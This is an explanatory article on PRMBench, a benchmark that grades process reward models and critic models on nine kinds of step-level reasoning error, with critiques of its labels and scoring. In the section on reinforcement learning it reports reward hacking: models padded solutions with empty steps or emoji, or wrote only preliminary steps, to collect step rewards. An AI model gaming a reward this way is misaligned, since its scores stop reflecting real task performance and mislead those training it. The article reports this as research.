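# PRMBench: testing whether process reward models detect different kinds of reasoning error

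## What are process reward models, and why test them on different kinds of error?

The PRMBench benchmark tests whether process reward models, which score a worked solution one step at a time, detect nine kinds of reasoning error. Song, Su and colleagues introduced it in *PRMBench* (2025), a paper at ACL, a major conference on language technology. The benchmark contains 6,216 test cases with 83,456 labelled steps.

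### Scoring the answer and scoring the steps

Given a mathematics problem, a language model usually writes out its working before the answer, and a simple program can split that working into steps at each new line. The working can be wrong even when the answer is right. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? The model's first step correctly multiplied 3 by 2 to get 6 masks a day. Its second step multiplied 6 by 2 to get the correct answer, 12, but based this on the nonsensical claim that "there are 2 days in a day".

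An outcome reward model gives one score to the whole solution. Developers usually train it on final answers, so this solution is labeled as good in the training data because 12 matches the answer key. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step. For a problem $x$ and steps $s_1, \dots, s_t$, it outputs a number $r_t$, typically between 0 and 1, that estimates the chance that step $t$ is sound given everything before it. A good PRM would score the first mask step near 1 and the second near 0.

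A general language model can do much the same job without special training when given the problem and the steps and prompted to judge each step. A model used this way is called a critic model. PRMBench evaluates critic models alongside PRMs. The two have since become more similar, because some newer PRMs write a short critique of a step before scoring it.

Early results on whether step scores were worth the effort were mixed. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that, on grade-school word problems, feedback on final answers alone gave nearly the same rate of wrong answers as feedback on steps, with far less labelling. But among solutions with the right answer, 12.4% of those from their best model trained directly on final answers had a bad step, compared with 3.8% for their best process-based method. Surprisingly, their outcome reward model's scores agreed with human step labels more often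 (85%) than with the final-answer labels it was trained on (77%). They guessed that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer internally, and warned that this might not hold outside such problems.

Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) made a much stronger case for PRMs. The OpenAI team used a larger model, far more human labels and MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Their PRM was better at picking out correct solutions than both an outcome reward model and a majority vote, and its lead grew with the number of candidate solutions.

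### What PRMs are for

In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N solutions to the same problem, the reward model scores them all, and the highest-scoring one becomes the answer. A PRM gives each step its own score, so best-of-N requires combining them into one score per solution, usually by multiplying the step scores or taking the lowest.

Whether step scores are multiplied or the minimum is taken can change which solution ranks first. Suppose one solution has ten steps that each score 0.95, and another has three steps that score 0.95, 0.95 and 0.70. Multiplication gives the long solution 0.60 and the short one 0.63, so the short one ranks first despite its doubtful step. Taking the minimum gives the long one 0.95 and the short one 0.70, so the long one ranks first. The difference was small for Lightman and colleagues. Choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, their PRM found a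 right answer for 78.2% of problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. With either method, an error lowers a solution's ranking only if the PRM gives the faulty step a low score.

The other main use is reinforcement learning, in which a training algorithm makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high reward. A PRM can supply a reward after every step, rather than a single outcome reward at the end, so the algorithm gets some indication of where a solution went wrong. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used this method to raise a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on grade-school problems from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% when the rewards came from an outcome reward model.

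A PRM's blind spots also do more harm in reinforcement learning. The standard method adds up the step rewards, so any step with a positive score raises the total, even if the solution didn't need it. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on MATH with a PRM's step scores added to a reward for correct answers. The model began to write large numbers of very short steps. "Understand pattern" scored 0.98 and "Find known numbers" scored 0.97, though neither contained any mathematics. Later steps shrank to a single word or an emoji, but these still scored between 0.1 and 0.2 and so raised the total. The model ended up less accurate than one trained only with the reward for correct answers. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without improving at what the score is meant to measure.

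*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports a related failure, in which a model learned to write only preliminary "thinking" steps, which scored well, without ever solving the problem. The team fixed this by crediting each step with the lowest reward from that point onward instead of the sum, so that extra steps could not add credit. Gao and colleagues had tried capping the rewards for a similar reason. These fixes limit what a model can gain from a wrong score, but the PRM still gives the wrong score. The documented cases mostly involve empty or repeated steps, but the same incentive would apply to a false step that a PRM rated highly, because the training algorithm has no other check on whether the step is true.

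Models still repeat early steps to collect partial credit, so the reward in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) includes a penalty of 0.3 for solutions that loop without reaching the answer. Cheng and colleagues note that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a prominent reasoning model, listed PRMs among their unsuccessful attempts.

PRMs are nonetheless used well beyond school mathematics. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at ACL in July 2026 as *A Comprehensive Survey of Process Reward Models*, describes PRMs that rank finished solutions, prune unpromising branches during a search and supply rewards in training. Developers apply them to partly written programs, database queries, web-browsing agents, robots, and medical and financial reasoning.

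### Where the step labels come from

A PRM learns what a faulty step is from labelled examples. There are three common sources of labels, and each has its own gaps.

The most direct way to get step labels is to pay people to write them. Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. Labellers marked each step as correct, neutral or incorrect ("positive", "neutral" or "negative" in the paper). The paper defines neutral in two slightly different ways. The main text reserves it for ambiguous steps, such as a poor suggestion that is technically valid. The labelling instructions use it for a step that is correct and easy to check but makes no progress towards the solution. On either definition, a true but pointless step would probably be labelled neutral. Lightman and colleagues counted neutral as correct when they scored solutions,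 so a PRM used this way has no basis for penalising padding.

PRM800K also contains little information about errors after the first, because labelling stopped at the first incorrect step for the great majority of solutions. The team deliberately showed labellers convincing solutions with wrong answers, so only 14.2% of the labelled solutions ended in a right answer, and cases like the face masks had little chance to appear. Human labels are also expensive, and Zheng and colleagues argue that they become unreliable when the problems are too hard for labellers to follow comfortably.

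*Math-Shepherd* replaced human labellers with an automatic method that needs only a known final answer for each problem. To label a step, Wang and colleagues had a language model continue the solution from that step eight times and checked the final answers. Under the "hard" rule, the step counts as correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer. Under the "soft" rule, its label is the fraction of continuations that do, so three successes out of eight give 0.375.

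But this measures whether the model can still reach the right answer after a step, not whether the step is true. The second mask step has already arrived at 12, so continuations from it would very likely end at 12, and the step would pass. A redundant step also passes, because it doesn't stop the model from finishing correctly. Conversely, a sound step in a hard problem gets marked incorrect if the model continuing from it isn't good enough to finish. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their labels were noisy. The PRM that rewarded emoji in the experiment by Gao and colleagues had learned from labels of this kind, which partly explains its behaviour.

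The remaining option is to have a strong language model judge each step directly and use its judgments as training labels. A PRM trained on these labels tends to miss the same errors as the judge. *SCAN* (2025) describes the approach as distilling a large model's ability to detect errors into a smaller one. How much the judge misses depends on the task. In *PRO-Step* (2026), which deals with question answering from retrieved documents, a model's step labels agreed with a human audit 84% of the time, on a sample of 50 solutions.

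Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba (2025) compared the three sources directly in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained PRMs on each kind of label and tested them on best-of-8, which counts correct final answers, and on *ProcessBench* (2024), which requires finding the earliest wrong step in a solution.

| Source of step labels | Training samples | Right answers, best-of-8 | ProcessBench score |
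|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (*Math-Shepherd* data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Continuations (Zhang and colleagues' data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge (same 860,000 solutions) | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human labels (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The PRM trained on human labels was by far the best at finding errors, despite having the least data. The one trained on the judge's labels came second, although when Zhang and colleagues ran the judge model itself as a critic on ProcessBench, it located the first error in only 36.6% of the faulty solutions to the hardest problems. The continuation-labelled PRM that scored highest on best-of-8 was much worse at finding errors. The best-of-8 differences were small, and none of the four PRMs beat a majority vote, which scored 66.2%.

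The mismatch makes sense because best-of-N checks only the final answer. A PRM isn't penalized for approving a flawed solution that reaches the right answer, and a stricter PRM may even score lower for rejecting it. Zhang and colleagues then tested PRMs on solutions with a right answer and a wrong step. Apart from the two PRMs they released, every openly available PRM they tried caught fewer than half of these on average. The original *Math-Shepherd* PRM caught 13.9%. Their own larger model, trained only on examples where the continuation method and the judge agreed about where the error was, caught 58.1%.

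### What earlier tests left out

By early 2025 researchers had good reason to test PRMs on steps directly, and a few benchmarks already did. Song and colleagues objected that these benchmarks treated error as a single category. The benchmarks measured how often a model recognised a wrong step, but not which kinds it recognised.

Papers also differ on what counts as an error. When a step states something true without justifying it, ProcessBench counts this as an error only if the missing justification affects the validity of the solution. *LeanPRM* (2026), which takes its labels from a program that checks formal proofs, marks the first unjustified step as faulty regardless. Its authors suspect that this difference explains most of their model's shortfall on ProcessBench, but they have not tested the idea.

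Song and colleagues illustrated their point with a solution written by OpenAI's o1. Its second step was redundant, and its fifth contradicted the third and relied on an incorrect theory. The *Math-Shepherd* PRM failed to flag the fifth step. Another PRM, ReasonEval-34B, flagged it but also flagged the fourth step, which was sound. A test that scores PRMs only on finding the first wrong step would count both results as failures without showing how they differ. Such a test could also give the same score to a PRM that overlooks contradictions and one that overlooks missing conditions. A tendency to reward padding, which reinforcement learning had already been shown to exploit, might not affect the score at all.

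## How was PRMBench built, and how does it grade a model?

To grade PRMs on each kind of error separately, Song and colleagues needed thousands of solutions with known errors. They started with correct solutions, had a language model insert one chosen kind of error into each, and recorded the steps where the error appeared.

### The nine sub-categories

The faults fall into three categories. Simplicity covers steps that add nothing, soundness covers false steps, and sensitivity covers missing conditions and disguised errors. Sensitivity also includes a control group of solutions with no faults. Song and colleagues name each sub-category after the ability a PRM needs, so the "Non-Redundancy" solutions contain redundant steps.

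| Category | Sub-category | What the solutions contain | Instances | Average error steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Non-Redundancy | Steps that could go without affecting the solution | 758 | 2.0 |
| Simplicity | Non-Circular Logic | Reasoning that loops back to an earlier step | 758 | 2.8 |
| Soundness | Empirical Soundness | A statement that contradicts established facts | 757 | 2.8 |
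| Soundness | Step Consistency | A step that conflicts with another step | 758 | 1.6 |
| Soundness | Domain Consistency | A rule that holds elsewhere but not in this problem | 757 | 1.8 |
| Soundness | Confidence Invariance | A false statement made with unwarranted certainty | 757 | 1.7 |
| Sensitivity | Prerequisite Sensitivity | Reasoning that ignores a necessary condition | 756 | 2.5 |
| Sensitivity | Deception Resistance | A subtly false statement that looks true | 750 | 2.3 |
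| Sensitivity | Multi-Solution Consistency | A different, fully correct solution to the same problem | 165 | 0 |

Several of the paper's examples use the same currency problem. In 1992 a scoop of gelato cost 1,200 lire in Italy and 1.50 dollars in the United States, and the task is to convert 1,000,000 lire to dollars at that rate. The correct solution gets 1,250. The redundant version repeats some of the arithmetic. The Empirical Soundness version adds a 10% transaction fee that isn't in the problem and gets 1,375. The Confidence Invariance version reaches 1,250 but then, after "a closer look", states that the answer should be 12,500.

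The example of a missing condition changes the problem from $|x-3|=5$ to $(\sqrt{x-3})^2=5$. The solution treats the two as the same and answers 8 and −2, but only 8 works, because −2 would put a negative number under the square root. The example of a disguised error is harder to spot and misuses the mean value theorem, which states that a smooth function's average rate of change over an interval equals its exact rate of change at some point inside. The theorem can fail for a function with three components, because each component may need a different point. The altered solution applies it to all three at once and claims to prove a false statement.

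The boundaries between sub-categories are loose. The confident claim of 12,500 also contradicts an earlier step, so it would fit Step Consistency just as well. The Domain Consistency example relies on a "property of cubic roots", $x^3=\sqrt[3]{x}$, which isn't a general rule in any domain. Among real numbers, it holds only for −1, 0 and 1. A low score in one sub-category is therefore weak evidence that a model has trouble detecting that exact kind of error.

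Circular logic is the least clear of the nine error types. Song and colleagues give a full example in the project's code repository. Three pencils and an eraser cost $1.24, five pencils and an eraser cost $1.82, and the task is to find the price of a pencil. The altered solution assumes 29 cents, calculates that the eraser costs 37 cents, and confirms that these prices also fit the second equation. The labels mark steps 3 to 5 as errors because they assume the result, but count steps 6 and 7, which finish the check and draw the conclusion, as correct. The two equations have only one solution, so guessing it and checking it against both is valid mathematics. A PRM that accepted every step would lose marks even though none of the steps is false.

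Multi-Solution Consistency tests whether a PRM wrongly flags errors in correct solutions, including ones that use an unusual method. Because these solutions contain no error steps, a model that accepts every step scores 100.

### Making the test cases

Song and colleagues built PRMBench from PRM800K, OpenAI's dataset of solutions with human-labelled steps. They chose fully correct solutions from both its training and test portions and dropped low-quality ones. They gave each solution to OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with the problem, the answer, a definition of one kind of fault and worked examples, and asked for reasoning that "appears plausible but is incorrect". GPT-4o could change steps, add steps or rewrite the problem. It had to return the new solution, lists of the modified steps and the steps containing errors, and a short explanation.

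For the Multi-Solution cases, QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, wrote new solutions to the problems. Song and colleagues discarded any that were wrong, unreasonable or not in the required format.

Five volunteers, each with a bachelor's degree or equivalent, then checked 10% of the instances, or about 620. For each instance, they judged first whether the altered solution could plausibly occur and was wrong in the intended way, and second whether it differed from the original. Over 92% of the instances passed the first check, and over 98% passed the second.

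The solutions in the 6,216 finished instances average 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are error steps. Song and colleagues used a similar method to build an extension, PRMBench-STEM, with 5,504 instances from physics, chemistry and biology.

The eight sub-categories with faults have almost the same number of instances, and the currency problem appears in three of them, so GPT-4o probably altered the same pool of about 760 solutions eight times, once for each sub-category, although the paper doesn't state this. Reusing problems would make comparisons between sub-categories fairer, because none could score lower just by having harder problems. The benchmark would also contain far fewer than 6,216 distinct problems.

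The first error comes at step 4.9 on average in the circular solutions and at step 11.4 in the confidently false ones. If a PRM judges late steps more accurately than early ones, its scores will differ between these sub-categories for reasons unrelated to the kind of error.

### Weaknesses in the faults and labels

Inserting faults gives a large, balanced sample of errors that might be rare in ordinary solutions, but inserted faults may not resemble natural ones. In the paper's Step Consistency example, the faulty step begins "Incorrectly substitute" and gives the correct expression alongside the wrong one. Another example, about a product of cosines, ends with a remark that "the mistake" didn't change the answer. A model trying to solve the problem would be unlikely to label its own errors this way, and a critic model could catch the first one from the wording alone.

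The solutions also come from few sources. In *LSR-Ben*, a benchmark for checking steps in science and logic, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count two solution generators for PRMBench and twelve for ProcessBench. They argue that a test should include solutions from many models, to cover the different ways of writing out reasoning that a PRM will have to handle in practice.

If close to 8% of the human-checked sample failed and that rate holds for the whole benchmark, nearly 500 instances have an implausible fault, the wrong kind of fault, or no fault. More importantly, neither of the volunteers' two questions covered whether GPT-4o had listed the right error steps. A solution could pass with the intended fault in step 6 and a mistaken label on step 8. The 92% therefore measures the quality of the alterations, and the accuracy of the 83,456 labels remains unknown.

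Steps that follow an error are especially hard to label, because a step can reason correctly from a false result. Sun and colleagues consider such steps so hard to judge that their benchmark, like ProcessBench, requires models to find only the first error. PRMBench labels every step, and the cosine example shows the difficulty. The solution uses a formula for adding sines where it should multiply them. The explanation places the error in steps 8 to 13, but the labels mark steps 8 to 15 as wrong. Step 9 only states the addition formula, which is true, and step 14 correctly notes that the detour doesn't help. Accepting these two steps would be defensible, but PRMBench would count two missed errors.

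The redundancy labels count any padding in the original solution as correct, because GPT-4o was instructed to list only modified steps as errors. One of the worked examples in its prompt asks for the value of $x^3-2x+1$ when $x^2-x-1=0$. The first four steps of the solution find $x$ with the quadratic formula, but the solution never uses the result and solves the problem by substitution. Those four steps meet the paper's definition of redundancy, yet the label marks only the one step that GPT-4o was supposed to have added, so PRMBench would penalise a PRM for also flagging the first four.

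GPT-4o and QwQ are also among the models that PRMBench grades. GPT-4o helped decide what counted as an error, so as a critic it may agree with the labels for reasons other than accuracy. Even so, it scored 66.8, below the leaders' 68.8. QwQ scored 100 on the alternative solutions it had written, but so did several other models.

PRMs trained on PRM800K may have seen the test's original solutions with every step labelled correct. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) excluded such models from its PRMBench results for this reason. The exposure could raise a PRM's score if the model flags inserted steps as unfamiliar, or lower it if the model accepts altered steps because they closely resemble ones labelled correct in training. Exposure doesn't guarantee a high score, since Llemma-PRM800k-7B, named after the dataset, scored only 52.0.

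Pisano and Navigli also question PRM800K itself. Its labellers qualified by agreeing with reference labels more than 75% of the time, so in the worst case a quarter of the labels could be wrong. The real error rate may be much lower, but some of the "fully correct" solutions probably contained errors before GPT-4o altered them.

### From step scores to PRMScore

PRMBench uses two scores per step, one for validity and one for redundancy. ReasonEval, a family of PRMs introduced in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024), produces both. Most PRMs give a single number, and Song and colleagues don't explain how they get a redundancy score from it. Critic models see two worked examples, then rate each step's validity and redundancy from −1 to 1.

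Each model then flags steps that score below its threshold and passes the rest. The choice of threshold can greatly affect the results. Skywork-PRM-7B scores 65.1 in the paper's main table but 36.2 in another table and on the PRMBench project page. It passed 88.5% of correct steps and caught 42.7% of error steps in the higher-scoring result, compared with 30.1% and 79.7% in the lower one. Song and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, but a higher threshold would produce this pattern because more steps would fall below it.

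The next stage is to compute an F1 score, which combines two quantities. For error steps, precision is the share of flagged steps that really are errors, and recall is the share of errors that the model flagged. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The F1 score for correct steps works the same way, with passed steps in place of flagged ones. PRMScore is a weighted sum of the two:

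$$\text{PRMScore} = w_1 \times F1_{\text{error}} + w_2 \times F1_{\text{correct}}$$

Song and colleagues write that they chose the weights to separate models as much as possible, but they don't give the values. Their results fit equal weights of 0.5. For example, ReasonEval-7B has an F1 of 90.8 on correct steps and 29.3 on error steps, and the average matches its PRMScore of 60.1. Pisano and Navigli also describe PRMScore as a simple average.

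For example, the redundant version of the currency problem has nine steps. According to the explanation, steps 4 and 7 are redundant because they repeat earlier arithmetic, which leaves seven correct steps.

Suppose a PRM passes all nine steps. Its recall on correct steps is 1 and its precision is 7/9, so its F1 on correct steps is 87.5. It catches no errors, so its F1 on incorrect steps is 0, and its PRMScore is about 43.8. A second PRM catches the error in step 4, misses the one in step 7 and wrongly flags step 9. One of its two flags is right and it finds one of the two errors, so its F1 on incorrect steps is 50. It passes six of the seven correct steps and one incorrect step, so its F1 on correct steps is about 85.7. Its PRMScore is about 67.9.

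A single label can shift these numbers considerably. The same example appears in GPT-4o's prompt, where the list of error steps also includes step 8, "That's the final answer." That label lowers the second PRM's score from 67.9 to 58.5, although its output hasn't changed.

Flagging step 9 isn't clearly a mistake either, because the step only restates the answer. The instructions for critic models include a worked example on the same currency problem, in which an identical closing sentence gets the highest possible redundancy score. A critic that followed this example would lose marks for flagging step 9.

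PRMBench pools steps from many solutions before computing F1, so one odd label has little effect on the final grade, but a mistake that recurs across hundreds of instances would still affect it.

### What guessing would score

Song and colleagues list a PRMScore of 50 for random guessing, with 50% accuracy on both correct and error steps. A coin flip would have those accuracies but a lower PRMScore. With an average of 2.1 error steps out of 13.4, about 84.3% of steps are correct. The figures below are calculated from that share and equal weights, and don't appear in the paper.

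| Strategy | F1, correct steps | F1, error steps | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every step | 0 | 27.1 | 13.5 |
| Flip a coin for each step | 62.8 | 23.9 | 43.3 |
| Pass every step | 91.5 | 0 | 45.7 |
| Flag 15.7% of steps at random | 84.3 | 15.7 | 50.0 |

Blind guessing can be expected to score at most 50. Let $p$ be the share of steps that are correct and $a$ the share that the guesser marks as correct. Its F1 on correct steps is the harmonic mean of $p$ and $a$, and its F1 on error steps is the harmonic mean of $1-p$ and $1-a$. A harmonic mean never exceeds the ordinary average, so the two F1 scores add up to at most 1 and their average is at most 0.5. The guesser reaches that limit only when $a=p$, meaning it flags steps as often as errors occur.

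A PRM that scores 48 therefore does worse than the best guesser but better than a coin flip or a model that passes every step. The grade also penalizes passing every step far less than flagging every step, because correct steps are much more common.

A PRM that marks every step as correct scores lower when errors are more common. It scores about 47 on Step Consistency, where 11% of steps are errors, about 42 on circular logic, where 27% are, and about 39 on PRMBench-STEM, where more than a third are. A lower score on PRMBench-STEM therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a PRM is worse at judging science.

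Song and colleagues score each category as the plain average of its sub-categories, so results on the 165 fault-free solutions make up a third of the sensitivity score. A model that accepted every step would average about 44 on simplicity and 46 on soundness, but 63 on sensitivity, without detecting any missing conditions or disguised errors.

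## Which models did PRMBench find weak, and in what ways?

The final version of the paper, from June 2025, grades 14 PRMs and 11 language models used as critics. Two reasoning models among the critics, Google's Gemini-2.0-thinking and OpenAI's o1-mini, share first place with 68.8. Human volunteers scored 83.8.

In the table below, the sensitivity column averages the scores for missing conditions and disguised errors. It leaves out the fault-free solutions. The two Qwen2.5-Math PRMs are the ones Zhang and colleagues released.

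| Model | Type | Overall | Simplicity | Soundness | Sensitivity (faulty solutions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-thinking | Critic | 68.8 | 66.2 | 71.8 | 63.0 |
| o1-mini | Critic | 68.8 | 64.6 | 72.1 | 63.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 68.2 | 54.6 | 73.9 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4o | Critic | 66.8 | 59.7 | 70.9 | 64.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 65.5 | 52.1 | 71.0 | 63.4 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | PRM | 65.1 | – | – | – |
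| ReasonEval-7B | PRM | 60.1 | 55.5 | 63.9 | 56.8 |
| Math-Shepherd | PRM | 47.0 | 47.1 | 45.7 | 47.9 |

Skywork-PRM-7B has no category scores here because the paper's detailed results for it contradict its overall score.

Song and colleagues concluded that PRMs lag behind the best general models. Most do, but the largest Qwen PRM beat the two leading general models, Gemini and o1-mini, at finding false steps and disguised errors. It tied Gemini at 60.3 on missing conditions, below o1-mini's 61.8, and trailed Gemini by more than 11 points on simplicity.

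The ranking of the top models is also tentative. To save money, the team ran o1-mini on only 394 instances. The ranking can also change with the number of worked examples in the prompt. Gemini-2.0-thinking beat GPT-4o by 68.8 to 66.8 with the usual two examples, but GPT-4o was slightly ahead, by 68.1 to 67.8, with none.

The human score of 83.8 comes from three volunteers, each with a bachelor's degree or equivalent, who judged 450 solutions, 50 from each sub-category. Each volunteer took three of the nine sub-categories, so only one person judged any given solution. We therefore can't tell how often people would agree with each other, and a difference in scores between two sub-categories may only reflect a difference between volunteers. Some of the 16 points they lost may also reflect doubtful labels rather than human mistakes. The score shows that people can do better than the models, but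 it isn't an upper limit on human performance or a measure of what mathematicians could do.

### The Skywork revision

Skywork-PRM-7B ranks 15th of 16 models on the PRMBench project page, with an old score of 36.2, but its newer score of 65.1 makes it the fourth-best PRM in the final paper. The smaller Skywork-PRM-1.5B went from 31.7 to 61.1.

These two changes matter for the paper's main claim. In the first version, the average PRM scored 50.1, almost the same as the 50 the paper gives for random guessing. Replacing only the two Skywork scores would have raised that average to about 55.

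The final paper still contains some of the old results, in its comparison of accuracies and in the detailed sub-category tables for circular logic, empirical soundness, missing conditions and disguised errors. For example, Skywork-PRM-7B scores 36.7 in the empirical soundness table but 67.1 in the step consistency table, which has the newer results. If the newer figures are right, the PRM averages in the four tables with old results are too low.

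Song and colleagues don't explain the revision in the paper or in their code repository's update log, though the log's last entry is from February 2025. The cause could have been a different threshold or a bug in the original evaluation.

### Passing too many steps, or too few

The main weakness PRMBench reports is positive bias, a tendency to pass steps whether or not they are sound. The average PRM passed 82.4% of correct steps but flagged only 35.5% of error steps. The table shows how much models differ. Its last column gives the share of each model's flags that were on error steps, calculated from the paper's F1 scores and accuracies.

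| Model | Correct steps passed | Error steps flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B (PRM) | 95.0% | 13.0% | 33% |
| ReasonEval-7B (PRM) | 95.5% | 21.2% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (PRM) | 93.8% | 38.7% | 54% |
| Gemini-2.0-thinking (critic) | 89.0% | 49.8% | 46% |
| GPT-4o (critic) | 82.9% | 58.2% | 39% |
| Math-Shepherd (PRM) | 51.5% | 61.1% | 19% |

ReasonEval-7B missed almost four in five error steps. GPT-4o caught far more, but it also flagged 17.1% of correct steps, and because correct steps are so common, most of its flags were wrong. Unlike most PRMs, Math-Shepherd flagged too many steps rather than too few. It caught more error steps than GPT-4o but also flagged nearly half of the correct ones.

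Song and colleagues give a second piece of evidence for positive bias. They compared each model's accuracy on the altered solutions with its accuracy on the correct originals, and took very similar accuracies as a sign that the model couldn't tell the two apart. RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B had a similarity of 95.0 out of 100. But a perfect judge would have a similarity of 100, because it would get every step right in both versions. The accuracies in the table are better evidence, since the similarity measure can't distinguish a biased model from an excellent one.

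Every model's overall score in the final main table is better than random guessing, although PRMBench also states that some models do worse. The lowest is Math-Shepherd's 47.0, compared with 43.3 expected from flipping a coin and 45.7 from marking every step correct.

A model can score near 50 without being able to tell error steps from correct ones. MetaMath-7B, a mathematical language model that PRMBench tested as a critic, scored 49.7, higher than Math-Shepherd, but it flagged 9.1% of both error steps and correct steps. Its flags therefore gave no information about which steps were wrong. Math-Shepherd also performed poorly, but it flagged error steps more often than correct ones (61.1% versus 48.5%).

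### A worked example

The paper gives step-by-step scores for one 16-step solution to the product-of-cosines problem mentioned earlier. Steps 1 to 7 correctly reduce the product to $\sin^2\frac{\pi}{8}\,\sin^2\frac{3\pi}{8}$. Steps 8 to 15, all labelled as errors, detour through the formula for a sum of sines and end with the right answer, 1/8, which the solution never derives.

Math-Shepherd passed seven of these eight steps, with scores between 64 and 79 out of 100. It flagged only step 15, the one with the right answer. ReasonEval-7B flagged steps 12, 13 and 15. GPT-4o flagged all eight, and Gemini-2.0-thinking flagged three.

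Missing step 12 is more serious than missing step 10. Step 10 applies the formula correctly to two sines, so it is true, though the result is useless here. Step 12 is false because it evaluates $2\sin\frac{\pi}{4}\cos\frac{\pi}{8}$ using 1 for the sine and $\frac{\sqrt{2}}{2}$ for the cosine, as if the angles had not been halved. Math-Shepherd gave this step 73.8 and Gemini gave it full marks. ReasonEval-7B barely caught it, with a score of 49.2.

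GPT-4o gave most of the error steps a score of 0 on a scale from −1 to 1. Song and colleagues interpret this as low confidence. But their prompt defines 0 as "partially correct with some mistakes", which reasonably describes a true formula in the wrong place.

The example is also unusual for Math-Shepherd, which flags most error steps across the benchmark. It shows a model missing errors, but RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B would have been a more typical case.

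### Are PRMs bad at redundancy, or trained to ignore it?

The biggest gap between PRMs and critics was on redundant steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B flagged 3.5% of them, and GPT-4o flagged 70.4%. But GPT-4o also flagged a third of the correct steps in the same solutions. Gemini-2.0-thinking did better overall, flagging 47.1% of redundant steps and only 9.1% of correct ones.

Song and colleagues treat this as a weakness of PRMs, but there is a good case that many PRMs were doing what they were trained to do. Neither PRM800K's labels, as Lightman and colleagues used them, nor labels based on continuations penalise padding, so a PRM trained on either should give a repeated but accurate calculation a high score.

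Some of the results fit this reading closely. RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B flagged 1.2% of redundant steps but 3.9% of correct ones, so it was more likely to accept a redundant step. This would make sense if the model estimates whether a step is true, because a repeated calculation is easy to check, but it would be odd if the model were checking for redundancy and doing it badly.

The comparison between PRMs and critics is also uneven, because critics rate redundancy separately from validity, while most PRMs give only one score. The critics' results suggest that PRMBench uses the redundancy score for the simplicity category and the validity score elsewhere. One critic, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, passed only 29.4% of correct steps in the redundancy solutions but more than 98% in every soundness sub-category, which is hard to explain if the same score decided both.

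ReasonEval provides a fairer test because it also scores redundancy separately, counting a step as redundant if it is valid but doesn't help solve the problem. ReasonEval-7B had the best redundancy result of any PRM, 61.0, so a separate score does seem to help. Even so, it flagged only 25.1% of redundant steps and 13.6% of the error steps in circular solutions, and the way its task was defined can't explain those misses.

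For a PRM with a single score, then, the low result mostly reflects what the score means, but it still matters to anyone who uses that score as a reward. The PRM in Gao and colleagues' experiment was never meant to judge usefulness, but models still exploited its failure to do so by filling their solutions with empty steps. Cheng and colleagues documented a similar failure, and their PRM, Pure-PRM-7B, flagged only 5.2% of redundant steps.

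The paper suggests training PRMs on fewer neutral steps. This would remove some examples that teach a PRM to accept redundant steps, but it wouldn't add any that teach it to flag them. Labelling redundant steps as redundant, and giving the PRM a separate output for them, seems more likely to work.

### Missing conditions and late errors

The critics had more trouble with missing conditions than with redundancy. The four proprietary models (GPT-4o, o1-mini and two versions of Gemini) flagged an average of 80.7% of error steps when a solution used a rule from the wrong domain, but only 35.4% when it ignored a necessary condition. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B showed the same pattern, with 58.7% and 24.1%. This is probably because a misapplied rule is visible in the solution, whereas a missing condition leaves each line looking normal, so the model has to work out what the solution should have checked.

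PRMs did best on false statements made with unwarranted certainty, where both Qwen PRMs scored over 78. In the paper's example of this error, the solution reaches the right answer and then gives a different one, so the contradiction is easy to see.

These errors also tend to come late. Song and colleagues found that Math-Shepherd and ReasonEval-7B detected errors better at later steps, while the proprietary critics were about equally good throughout. But the kind of error varies with position, so PRMs may look better at late steps partly because the errors there are easier to detect. Comparing early and late errors within one sub-category would help separate the effect of position from that of error type.

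### Physics, chemistry and biology

On PRMBench-STEM, the extension to science, the average PRM scored between 55.2 and 55.6 in each subject, compared with 57.7 on the original benchmark. Song and colleagues describe this as weaker performance, but in biology eight of the 13 PRMs scored higher than they had in mathematics. Large drops by the other five pulled the average down. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B rose to 73.7 in biology, 71.4 in chemistry and 71.1 in physics, although it was trained for mathematics.

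Part of this split comes from the higher share of error steps in PRMBench-STEM, which raises the score of a PRM that flags many steps and lowers the score of one that flags few, even if both judge steps as well as before. One can estimate this effect by keeping each model's accuracies from the original benchmark and changing only the share of error steps to match the biology set.

| PRM | Original score | Expected in biology from the error rate alone | Actual score in biology |
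|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 47.0 | 54.6 | 53.1 |
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | 54.2 | 49.4 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 68.2 | 66.8 | 73.7 |

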